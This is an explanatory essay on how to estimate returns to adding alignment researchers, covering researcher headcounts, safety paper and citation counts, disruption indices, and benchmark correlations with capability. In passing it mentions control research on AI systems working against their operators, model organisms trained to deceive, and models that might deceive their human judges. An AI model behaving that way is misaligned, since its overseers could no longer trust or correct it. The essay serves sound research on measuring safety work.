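# Measuring alignment research output to estimate returns to scale

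## What an estimate of returns to more researchers requires

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Companies, universities, charities and governments all employ people to do it. Their decision about how many to hire depends on how much more progress would follow if the number of alignment researchers doubled.

An estimate of returns to more researchers requires a measure of input, a measure of output, and a rule connecting the two. Input is usually the number of full-time-equivalent researchers (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or the equivalent in part-time work. Output is the progress those researchers make. Economists who study growth have been refining the rule since the 1990s.

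Returns to more researchers can mean the returns to doubling the workforce overnight or to growing it steadily over twenty years. In the first case, twice as many people work on the same problems, and some of them will repeat each other's work. In the second, newcomers have time to spread out, so there is less duplication, but the field uses up its easy ideas and each further step takes more effort than the last. A field could have high returns in one case and low returns in the other, so anyone making an estimate has to specify which case it covers.

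### The Jones law of motion

The economist Charles Jones proposed a rule in 1995 that keeps these two effects apart. He wrote it for total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and others have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods from the research group Epoch AI, give it in this form:

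(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of output, which in alignment would be some measure of accumulated progress. The left-hand side is A's growth rate, the fraction by which A rises per year. I is the input, here the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how the speed of progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, so a doubled workforce makes progress twice as fast if λ = 1, about 41 per cent faster if λ = 0.5, and no faster if λ = 0. Values above one are possible in principle, if researchers make each other more productive.

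The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as it accumulates. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same workforce produces, and if β = 2, it cuts that rate to a quarter.

So λ alone settles the overnight doubling, at least for the first day. Sustained growth involves both exponents. Suppose researchers increase at a steady rate g_I and output at a steady rate g_A. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I, and their product stays constant only if the two rates cancel:

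λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore g_A / g_I = λ/β = r

Economists call r the returns to research effort. If r is 0.5, the workforce has to grow by two per cent for every one per cent of growth in output. Along a steady path, output A is proportional to I^r, where I is the size of the workforce. A field that doubles its workforce once, and then lets it grow at the old rate, therefore ends up with 2^r times the output it would otherwise have had, while output growth gradually returns to its old rate.

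In a hypothetical field, the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent a year and output by 10 per cent, both compounding continuously, so r = 0.5. If the workforce suddenly doubles, output will eventually be 41 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. How soon it gets there depends on λ and β separately. If λ = 1 and β = 2, output growth immediately jumps from 10 to 20 per cent a year, and after five years output is 28 per cent above its original path. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, growth rises only to 14 per cent, and output is 16 per cent above that path after five years.

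Both pairs of exponents have the same r and fit the field's earlier history perfectly, so no amount of that history could distinguish them. This matters a good deal to anyone who cares what alignment researchers solve within five years, because r determines only what they solve eventually.

### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The derivation suggests a shortcut called the ratio estimate, which is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. People use it because it needs very little data.

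The best-known work of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version assumes λ = 1, so the long-run growth rate of output equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. Chip density grew at about 35 per cent a year and research effort at about 6.8 per cent, which gives a β of 0.2 and an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the paper puts β above 3, so r is roughly 0.3.

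Semiconductors had a far higher r than the economy at large, even though output growth per researcher fell faster in semiconductors. The number of chip researchers rose so quickly that progress per researcher fell quickly, although ideas were getting harder to find only slowly. So if alignment researchers each achieve less than they did ten years ago, we could infer little about r from that alone.

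Erdil and colleagues explain that Bloom and colleagues estimate β by comparing how far research productivity fell between two periods with how much A rose over the same time. For the American economy, this gives an r of about 0.32, slightly higher than the 0.27 from plain division.

Division is exact when input and output both grow exponentially, and nearly right when input rises steadily and λ is large. Outside those conditions it can be badly wrong. For the chess engine Stockfish, division gives 2.4, while a fitted model gives 0.83. We have no particular reason to assume steady exponential growth in a young field whose staff and methods are both changing fast.

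Better methods fit the whole equation to a series of dated observations. With three unknowns (θ, β and λ), this requires at least four readings of A, and more if the data are noisy. It also requires a history in which input and output did not rise closely together. Erdil and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with American productivity data. The correlation between input and output is 0.974, so for separating λ from β, 67 annual observations are equivalent to about three.

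They also tested whether the number of researchers affects productivity at all in those data, and could not rule out that it has no effect (λ = 0, p = 0.13). They think anyone who believes that more researchers drove American productivity must have reasons from outside the data set. The ratio estimate could not have revealed this problem, because dividing the growth rate of one rising series by that of another always gives a positive number. Counts of alignment papers have also been rising, so dividing their growth rate by that of staff would give a positive number whether or not the added staff caused the increase in papers.

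### Counting the researchers

Input is the easier of the two series to get for alignment, but the available figures are still rough. The most detailed public count is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). It covers AI safety, which is broader than alignment. Its technical list includes evaluation institutes, AI security companies and a little forecasting, and its non-technical list includes policy institutes and campaign groups. McAleese estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025, compared with about 300 and 100 in his 2022 count.

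| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year between the two counts | Growth per year in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Together | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

The gaps between the last two columns come from how McAleese built the data. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, staff on LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. For earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had had its current number of staff since its founding, so the series includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. When a reader objected that the figure of about 50 for 2015 looked too high and that 30 at most would be more accurate, McAleese agreed.

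Inflated headcounts for the early years make the fitted growth rate of 21 per cent too low, and any r calculated from it too high. They also inflate any total of person-years over the period. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 headcounts directly avoids this problem, but the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. Some of the apparent doubling therefore comes from better searching, and an r based on it would be too low.

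The estimate of r depends on which growth rate is used for the input. If an output measure grows by 20 per cent a year, r is about 0.95 using the fitted technical rate and about 0.5 using the growth rate of the combined count.

McAleese's list also leaves people out. At companies, he counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how trained models work internally), and he acknowledged that many other employees might contribute some of the time. A list built from organisations can also easily miss university researchers who do similar work under another name. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

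An undercount distorts the estimate of r only if the list's coverage changes over time. If the list always missed half the field, its growth rate would still be right, and r depends only on growth rates. But the upward revisions suggest that coverage does change.

For 2026 there is only a partial update. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies. The tally reportedly came to about 373 people at four companies, some 200 of them at OpenAI. The year before, McAleese had estimated that OpenAI had 15 technical and 10 governance staff. Hiring can hardly explain a gap of that size, so Olson and McAleese must have counted different kinds of work. Their figures are therefore a poor basis for calculating growth.

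Another option is to measure safety's share of company research instead of counting researchers. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tries this, and its author considers the measurement accurate but doubts its connection to the quantity of interest.

### What belongs in the input

Counting researchers more accurately would not solve the problem, because it is unclear whom to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new field's workforce often grows far faster under a narrow definition than under a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. For example, the number of people working on reward hacking or AI control could grow tenfold while the number working on machine learning safety in general only doubled.

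Even in the semiconductor industry, which has audited accounts and a single agreed measure of success, the estimate of r can depend heavily on how research effort is defined. In Bloom and colleagues' baseline, research effort grows by 6.8 per cent a year. That falls to 4.8 per cent when they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and rises to 13.6 per cent when they look at Intel alone. With chip density growing at 35 per cent a year in every case, r is about 7.3 with the patent weighting and 2.6 for Intel alone.

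Computing power is a separate difficulty, because much alignment research consists of experiments on large models, which need hardware as well as people. If both have been growing, an estimate based on headcount alone attributes some of the hardware's contribution to the researchers. In the invented field, if the true input is the geometric mean of researchers and computing power, and computing power grows at 60 per cent a year, the combined input grows at 40 per cent and r falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling the researchers without buying more hardware then raises the combined input by only 41 per cent and output by about 9 per cent, whereas the estimate based on headcount alone implied a 41 per cent rise in output.

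Advances from neighbouring fields have a similar effect. When alignment researchers borrow a technique from mainstream machine learning, their output rises, but a count of alignment researchers leaves out the technique's inventors.

An estimate also has to account for differences in researchers' ability. If organisations hire the strongest candidates first, the next hundred people will on average contribute less than the last hundred did. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by dividing research spending by the average earnings of graduates, so that a weaker researcher who is paid less counts as less than one. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu arguing that this correction may not be enough. It would be even less reliable in alignment, where a charity and a large AI company may pay very different salaries for similar work. McAleese makes no such correction, and counts a research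 fellow in a first job and the head of a laboratory team as one researcher each.

Whether to adjust for quality depends on what the estimate is for. Adjusting makes input grow more slowly than headcount, which raises r. The adjusted estimate is the right one for understanding how ideas accumulate, but the unadjusted one may be more useful to a funder who can only hire from the people still available.

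Measuring spending instead doesn't solve these problems. When a lot of money arrives at once, it bids up salaries, so twice the budget buys less than twice the research. Progress may also attract researchers, as well as result from their work, because people and money move into an area when it looks promising. The usual remedy is to find something that affected progress only by changing the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in computer chess and did not find one.

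### The missing output series

All of these problems concern I. The economists at least had a usable A for chips (transistors per chip), crops (bushels per acre) and the economy at large (total factor productivity). None of these measures is perfect, and economists infer productivity from a model instead of observing it. Published estimates of Chinese productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 range from about zero to 3.6 per cent a year, depending largely on whose national income figures they use. But researchers broadly agree on what such measures are supposed to track.

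Alignment has no agreed series for A. Bloom and colleagues chose cases for which they could find matching output and input data. They dropped the falling price of light, which has an excellent output record, because they could not work out whose research to count. Alignment has the opposite problem, with a usable but imprecise list of researchers and no output data to match it.

The Jones law applies to a quantity that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does, so a measure that merely increases is not enough. For a given measure X, it may be unclear whether A should be X, its logarithm or its exponential, and r depends on the choice. Squaring the invented field's output makes it grow at 20 per cent a year instead of 10 and raises r to 1, although the research itself has not changed. A transistor count has natural units, but a score out of 100 on a test of honesty does not,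 and it cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100.

Medicine is perhaps the closest precedent. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and input in number of publications. Between 1975 and 2006, output per publication fell by a factor of 1.2, or by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only publications about clinical trials. They reported no β for these cases because the result would have depended on the units. Alignment has no equivalent of years of life saved, so publications, the input in the cancer study, become a candidate measure of output.

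## Paper and citation counts

Publications are the easiest measure of alignment output to track over time, because conferences list accepted papers, databases record citations, and a language model can now sort tens of thousands of abstracts at little cost. Several groups have counted AI safety papers this way, and their estimates of the field's growth range from about 33 per cent a year to more than doubling every year.

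### Four counts and their growth rates

A 2026 tracker covers three of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its developers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2 per cent) in the safety class. The number of safety papers per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count is already 999, excluding NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year.

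The number of safety papers grew by about 109 per cent a year, from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. This rate is sensitive to the small 2019 count, and would be 86 per cent if there had been 18 papers in 2019 instead of 9. The conferences also grew, from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025, so safety's share of accepted papers grew more slowly, by about 62 per cent a year.

Five leading conferences, including the tracker's three, published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Acceptance rates at the tracker's three conferences stayed between 20 and 30 per cent, so those conferences grew largely because people submitted more papers.

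*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) made a similar count to find out whether safety research deals with racial harm. It covered ten conferences, adding several on language processing and AI ethics. Among 69,290 papers, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or about 107 per cent a year. This is close to the tracker's growth rate, but the two estimates are hardly independent. Both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and the tracker's three conferences supply 59 per cent of Silva's papers.

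For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where alignment researchers share ideas, and 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Output rose from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, or by at least 82 per cent a year over five years. Measuring over four years may be fairer, because they gathered the data in March 2022, when the last complete year was 2021. That gives at least 111 per cent a year. Part of the increase reflects a new place to publish, since the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018.

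Kirchner and colleagues' arXiv series at first seemed to drop sharply after 2019, while their forum series kept climbing. They suspected their collection method, because they had started from a 2020 bibliography and added later papers by hand, so they were more likely to have missed recent work. To check, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 papers to the original 707. With these papers included, the arXiv series grew after 2019 about as fast as the forum series.

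The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one paper from the comparison group, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75 per cent of the time. The correction was still needed, because anyone estimating returns from the first version of the arXiv series would have concluded that the field was producing less each year as it grew.

By far the largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, with growth of 315 per cent over the period, or about 33 per cent a year. An update for 2018–2023, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 articles, with growth of 312 per cent, again about 33 per cent a year. The current edition of ETO's online almanac covers 2019–2024 and reports that safety articles with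 an American author increased by 66 per cent and those with a Chinese author by 365 per cent.

| Count | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference tracker | 2019–2025 | 9 to 744 papers | 109% |
| Silva, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 34 to 1,282 papers | 107% |
| Kirchner and colleagues, forum posts and arXiv papers | 2017–2022 | under 20 to over 400 items | at least 82% |
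| ETO, all English-language articles | 2017–2022 | up 315% | 33% |
| ETO, all English-language articles | 2018–2023 | up 312% | 33% |
| ETO, articles with a Chinese author | 2019–2024 | up 365% | 36% |
| ETO, articles with an American author | 2019–2024 | up 66% | 11% |

### How much depends on the definition of safety

ETO counts research that aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. Its definition covers unwanted bias, explanations of model decisions, robustness to unusual inputs and alignment with human intentions. A paper on how a car's vision system copes with fog would probably qualify. The tracker and Silva put most work of that kind in their other classes and reserve "safety" for research on highly capable systems that might escape control, pursue the wrong goals or help someone cause a catastrophe.

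The choice of definition affects the trend as well as the total. In both of ETO's reports, safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research, so under the broad definition safety research grew roughly as fast as AI research overall. At the tracker's three conferences, safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

Some of this contrast arises because the two sources cover different years. The tracker's count rose only from 26 to 48 between 2020 and 2022, or 36 per cent a year, which is close to ETO's rate. Most of the surge came after 2023, the last year ETO's second report covers. ETO also includes publications of every kind, while the tracker includes only papers from three selective conferences.

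Silva's data allow a cleaner comparison because they include a count of AI ethics papers at the same ten conferences. Those papers, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and misinformation, increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or 31 per cent a year. Counting them as safety papers would give totals of 352 in 2020 and 2,495 in 2025, and reduce annual growth from 107 per cent to 48 per cent.

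The definition of safety research can also make the field appear to grow when people are still doing the same kind of work. Under Silva's rules, a paper on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability research and one on fooling a large language model counts as safety research, so a researcher who switched from the first to the second in 2023 became a safety researcher in the data. Many people have made that sort of move. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that language-model research grew by 886 per cent between 2019 and 2024, or about 58 per cent a year. That boom must explain some of the growth in the narrow safety counts, but it is hard to say how much.

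To train ETO's classifier, its developers wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article concerned safety and used them to label a large training set. Most of the rules looked for keywords, but ETO also mentions publication year as a clue. If being recent made an article more likely to get a safety label, some of the growth in the count is an artifact of the labeling method.

Borderline papers add further uncertainty. Silva's first pass found 3,172 candidate safety papers, and a second pass removed nearly a third of them because safety was only a side note. When a different model repeated the second pass on a sample of safety and ethics papers, the two agreed on 85 per cent. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most papers pass, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. The growth rate is probably more reliable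 than the count, since the series has the same shape before and after the second pass.

### What the counts leave out

Even under a narrow definition, conference papers are an unrepresentative sample of alignment research. Only 9 of the tracker's 2,328 papers concern control, the study of how to contain an AI system that may be working against its operators. Only 5 concern model organisms, models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study that behaviour. Silva found 2 papers on control and 3 on model organisms. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of Silva's safety papers, while control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together made up 1.3 per cent.

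The tracker's developers acknowledge that it doesn't count workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research, so its counts don't show that almost nobody works on control. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. A count of conference papers therefore misses a larger share of theory than of experiments, and if theorists become a smaller part of the field, the count will grow faster than the field does.

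Paper and citation counts can also miss research done at companies. ETO's *Documentation* warns that commercial research may never be published, and that nobody knows how much of it there is. This matters more for alignment than for most academic subjects, because several of the largest safety teams work inside AI companies. A technique that a company uses to train its own models could be a major advance without adding to either count.

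Adding forum posts fills part of the gap, but a writer can publish as many as he likes. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the 988 items that Kirchner and colleagues grouped under alignment foundations, the attempt to work out the field's basic concepts. If one prolific author splits an idea into five short posts instead of writing one long one, a subfield's measured output can rise noticeably.

A more serious problem is that a paper count gives every paper equal weight. A paper that tries a known attack on a newly released model adds as much to the count as one that opens a new line of research. If the mix of papers stayed the same, annual progress would still grow at the same rate as the count. But suppose the number of papers doubles every year while the average paper contributes 40 per cent less than the year before. The count then grows by 100 per cent a year, but annual progress grows by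 only 20 per cent (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). To correct for this, we would need to know how much the average paper contributes, which is what we hoped to learn from the count.

ETO's definition tends to leave out work that proposes new directions. It excludes research agendas, and articles that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later research are less likely to qualify. This is a sensible way to keep a database tidy, but it may drop some of the most useful work in a field that is still trying to state its problems clearly.

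### Papers and researchers from different populations

A returns estimate compares output with the number of people who produced it, so both series should describe the same group. In AI safety, they mostly describe different groups. The tracker's developers searched the full text of each safety paper for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They could retrieve 954 of the 999 papers from 2026, and linked only 150 of those to a tracked organisation or funder. Roughly five papers in six came from elsewhere, mainly universities. The developers estimate that they missed about 10 per cent of affiliations, which would barely change these proportions.

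McAleese built his headcount from a list of safety organisations, so it leaves out most of these authors. The tracker also credits a paper to the safety community when its only connection is that its authors thank a funder. McAleese had no reason to list a university laboratory that once received a grant, so the overlap may be even smaller than 150 papers suggests. His headcount also includes people at companies and evaluation institutes whose work rarely appears at conferences.

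The mismatch has been growing. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tracked organisation or funder. Over the next seven years, the number of papers with such a link rose to 150, or by about 63 per cent a year, while the number of all safety papers rose by about 96 per cent a year. Both rates are based on very few papers in the first year and an incomplete final year. Still, they suggest that restricting the output series to papers by people the headcount might include would cut its growth rate by about a third.

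Even if the two populations matched perfectly, r would equal 1 whatever the papers contain, as long as each researcher wrote the same number of papers every year. Suppose each of I researchers writes two papers a year, and let A be the total number of papers so far. A then increases by 2I each year, so its growth rate is 2I/A. This is the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = 1, which gives r = 1. A value above or below 1 could only mean that researchers had begun to write more or fewer papers each.

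Vincent Larivière, an information scientist at the University of Montreal, calculates that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled worldwide between 1996 and 2023 (Matthews, 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*). That is about 2.6 per cent a year, which is small compared with the growth rates in the table. But nobody has shown that the number of papers per alignment researcher has grown at the same pace.

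### What the counts are good for

Still, paper counts are a good way to follow how much attention AI researchers give to safety. They are also cheap enough that a small grant paid for the tracker. Its developers published their prompts, code and data, so anyone can rerun the classification next year, with a different definition if they prefer. Paper counts are easier to repeat using the same method than expert surveys or lists of open problems.

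The basic sorting also seems reliable. A second model, from a different developer, repeated Silva's first pass on a sample and agreed with the first model on whether to keep or drop about 98 per cent of the papers (kappa 0.89). As with the headcount, steady errors would not change the growth rate. Both conference counts more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 101 papers to 370 in the tracker and from 160 to 580 in Silva's data, which would be difficult to explain as a classification error.

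Funders can use such figures to see where academic interest has gone and which topics conferences barely cover. They should be more careful when using them to decide what to fund. The tracker's developers conclude from their trends that the field should now work on the quality, relevance and diversity of research instead of only adding papers and researchers. They may well be right, but their data cannot support this conclusion because they did not measure quality, and they say they lack a score for how much a paper reduces serious risks.

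### Citations as a measure of quality

The usual way to avoid treating all papers alike is to weight them by citations. AI safety articles average more citations than AI articles as a whole. In ETO's first report, the averages were 33 for safety and 16 for AI, and in the second they were 28 and 16. In ETO's current almanac, articles with an American author average 48.1 citations in AI safety and 33.9 in AI as a whole, while those with a Chinese author average 35.5 and 22.3.

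A small minority of papers accounts for most of the citations behind these averages. ETO lists the 10 per cent of safety articles with the most citations in each year. American authors contributed to 1,643 of these, which averaged 235.3 citations. So about 14 per cent of American safety articles received about 68 per cent of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18. A citation-weighted output series would mostly reflect citations to a few hundred papers a year, and one very popular paper could change its growth rate.

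Citations also take years to accumulate. ETO's average for safety papers fell from 33 to 28 when it dropped 2017 from the period and added 2023, and a likely reason is that the added papers were newer. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also suggests that this lag may explain a recent decline in citations, since papers published after 2020 have had little time to collect them. An output series based on raw citation totals would always fall in its latest years, making recent researchers look less productive than earlier ones. Counting only the citations a paper receives in its first five years solves this, but we would have to wait until 2031 to measure the output of 2026.

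Citations per paper also depend on how fast a field grows. Suppose there are two fields in which each new paper cites ten earlier papers from its own field. If the first field's literature doubles every year, there is one new paper for each old one, so the average old paper gains ten citations a year. If the second field's literature grows by 25 per cent a year, the average old paper gains 2.5. The first field's papers look four times as influential, although they may be no better. This probably explains little of ETO's gap between safety and AI, because the two grew at about the same rate under ETO's broad definition. It would matter a great deal under the narrow definition, by which safety has grown much faster than neighbouring fields.

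Reference lists are getting longer too, at least in some parts of computing. *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (Oppenlaender, 2024) reports that the average number of references per article at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, has risen almost linearly since the organisers changed an editorial policy in 2016. If that continues, the average article in 2030 will cite almost 130 works. When authors cite more works, each citation is weaker evidence that a paper mattered, and a citation series that spans the change will show progress that did not happen.

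A citation shows that someone used or discussed a paper, but people also cite alignment papers for reasons unrelated to alignment. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers the second scores highly. Researchers worried about dangerous AI developed the method to make systems pursue what people want, but it also turned language models that rambled and ignored instructions into products people would pay for.

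The essay *Is AI alignment on track?* credits the method with making ChatGPT possible and calls it the biggest success of alignment researchers who feared human extinction. It adds that anyone who denies that the method is real alignment must accept that alignment researchers started a race towards more powerful AI without making any alignment progress. Whether or not the method counts as alignment, a large share of the citations come from people who want a better product.

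How to score such a paper depends on what one thinks alignment requires. Someone who expects today's techniques to keep working on stronger systems can treat the citations as evidence of useful alignment research, because a method that companies rely on has at least passed a practical test. Those who expect the techniques to fail once models can deceive their human judges will think the citations mainly reflect commercial demand. Citation data cannot settle that disagreement, and they systematically favour alignment work that also has commercial uses. A theoretical result about systems that do not exist yet will look minor even if it later proves essential.

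### Citations in large fields

Citations may also become a worse guide as a field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in subjects that publish many papers a year, the most cited papers tend to stay the most cited, and new papers seldom become highly cited and are unlikely to displace existing work. They also found that the new papers that do become highly cited seldom do so by gradually gathering attention.

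Their explanation is that readers with too many papers to read fall back on well-known works, and authors who want an audience cite those works. If so, adding researchers could slow the spread of new ideas, and λ, the exponent for people working at the same time, would be low. But the same citation pattern could appear if researchers were making discoveries at the usual rate and citing classics out of habit. Citations would then be a less accurate measure of progress.

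In their supplementary material, Chu and Evans also raise the possibility that a young field tries many approaches, settles on a fruitful one, and grows because it has settled. Time would then cause both the growth and the concentration of citations, and their analysis cannot rule this out. Alignment is young and, under the narrow definitions, still small, so it may not have reached the stage they describe. But most of its papers now appear at machine-learning conferences, and machine learning is one of the most crowded fields.

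### The dispute over disruption

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how disruptive new work is, meaning whether it replaces old work or only extends it. Their 2023 paper in *Nature* covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents across six decades, according to the University of Minnesota, where Funk works. They reported that both papers and patents had become less disruptive.

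Their disruption index uses all later papers that cite either a given paper or something in its reference list, up to five years after the paper's publication. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average of these values. For example, if 10 later papers cite the paper alone, 30 cite it together with its references, and 60 cite only the references, the score is (10 − 30)/100, or −0.2. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) explains that a score of −1 marks a paper that purely builds on earlier work, and +1 a paper that makes earlier work obsolete.

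The index gives a paper with no references a perfect +1 after a single citation, because nobody can cite references that do not exist. Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), argue that such cases produced the decline. They checked a random sample of a hundred papers and patents with a score of +1 and no recorded references. They found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents had references that the database had missed. These errors were more common for older work, which made it look more disruptive. When Holst and colleagues allowed for them, the decline vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

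Other critics attribute the decline in disruption scores to longer reference lists. The more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it also cites one of its sources, which lowers scores even if science has not changed. Macher and colleagues, in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), point to references that fall outside the data set, and find that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

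Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied to Holst and colleagues that the decline remains substantial even with the data, index and exclusions these critics recommend. They add that the critics' data contain three times as many works without references as theirs, and that nearly 100 studies have documented a decline, some without using citations. The existence of a decline therefore looks better supported than its size. An estimate of returns depends on total progress, though, and the number of breakthroughs can rise while the average score falls if the number of papers grows fast enough. Even an undisputed fall in the average would therefore not show whether output was growing or shrinking.

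Alignment research would be especially hard to score. Forum posts usually link to earlier work instead of listing references, and a database that recorded no references for them would rate almost every cited post as revolutionary. The five-year wait is also a problem, because the newest papers with a complete score in 2026 are from 2021. By the tracker's count, its three conferences accepted only 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021.

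## Benchmark scores compared across models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Running the same benchmark on models from several years gives a series of dated scores, which has some advantages over a count of papers. Benchmarks measure what models do, which is what alignment research is meant to change. A technique that makes a company's models behave better therefore counts even if the company keeps it secret, and papers that change nothing don't count.

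But a benchmark score measures the whole model, and safety researchers are only some of the people who shaped it. Others gave it more data and computing power. If that also raises the safety score, scores will rise over time even in years when alignment researchers achieve nothing. Dividing the growth rate of scores by the growth rate of alignment staff would then credit those staff with other people's work.

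### Measuring the overlap with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their main analysis covers 26 chat models with public weights, including several versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. They repeated it on 27 base models, which predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

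The analysis started with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each column was rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. The first principal component was then calculated, which is the weighted sum of the twelve columns that varies most from model to model.

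This component captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table for chat models and 78.3 per cent for base models, so a single number summarises most of the differences between models. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would capture only about 8 per cent. Ren and colleagues use a model's value on this component as its capability score. Among chat models, the scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

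Next, they adjusted each safety benchmark's scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100 per cent (or 1) if the rankings match, −100 per cent if one reverses the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation.

For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. For chat models, the average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability benchmarks is hardly distinct from another capability test. They treat correlations below 40 per cent as low.

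| Area | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | not given |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral judgments) | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 90.5% |
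| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| Resistance to attack | ANLI (misleading text) | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −88.6% | −90.6% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely capture general capability. Their main measures of alignment are MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for one of two anonymous models. Both reward helpful answers, which more capable models give more often. Neither tests whether a model would pursue a goal its developers never intended. Ren and colleagues say that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. So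 the result is stronger evidence against using these benchmarks to measure alignment progress than against alignment research itself.

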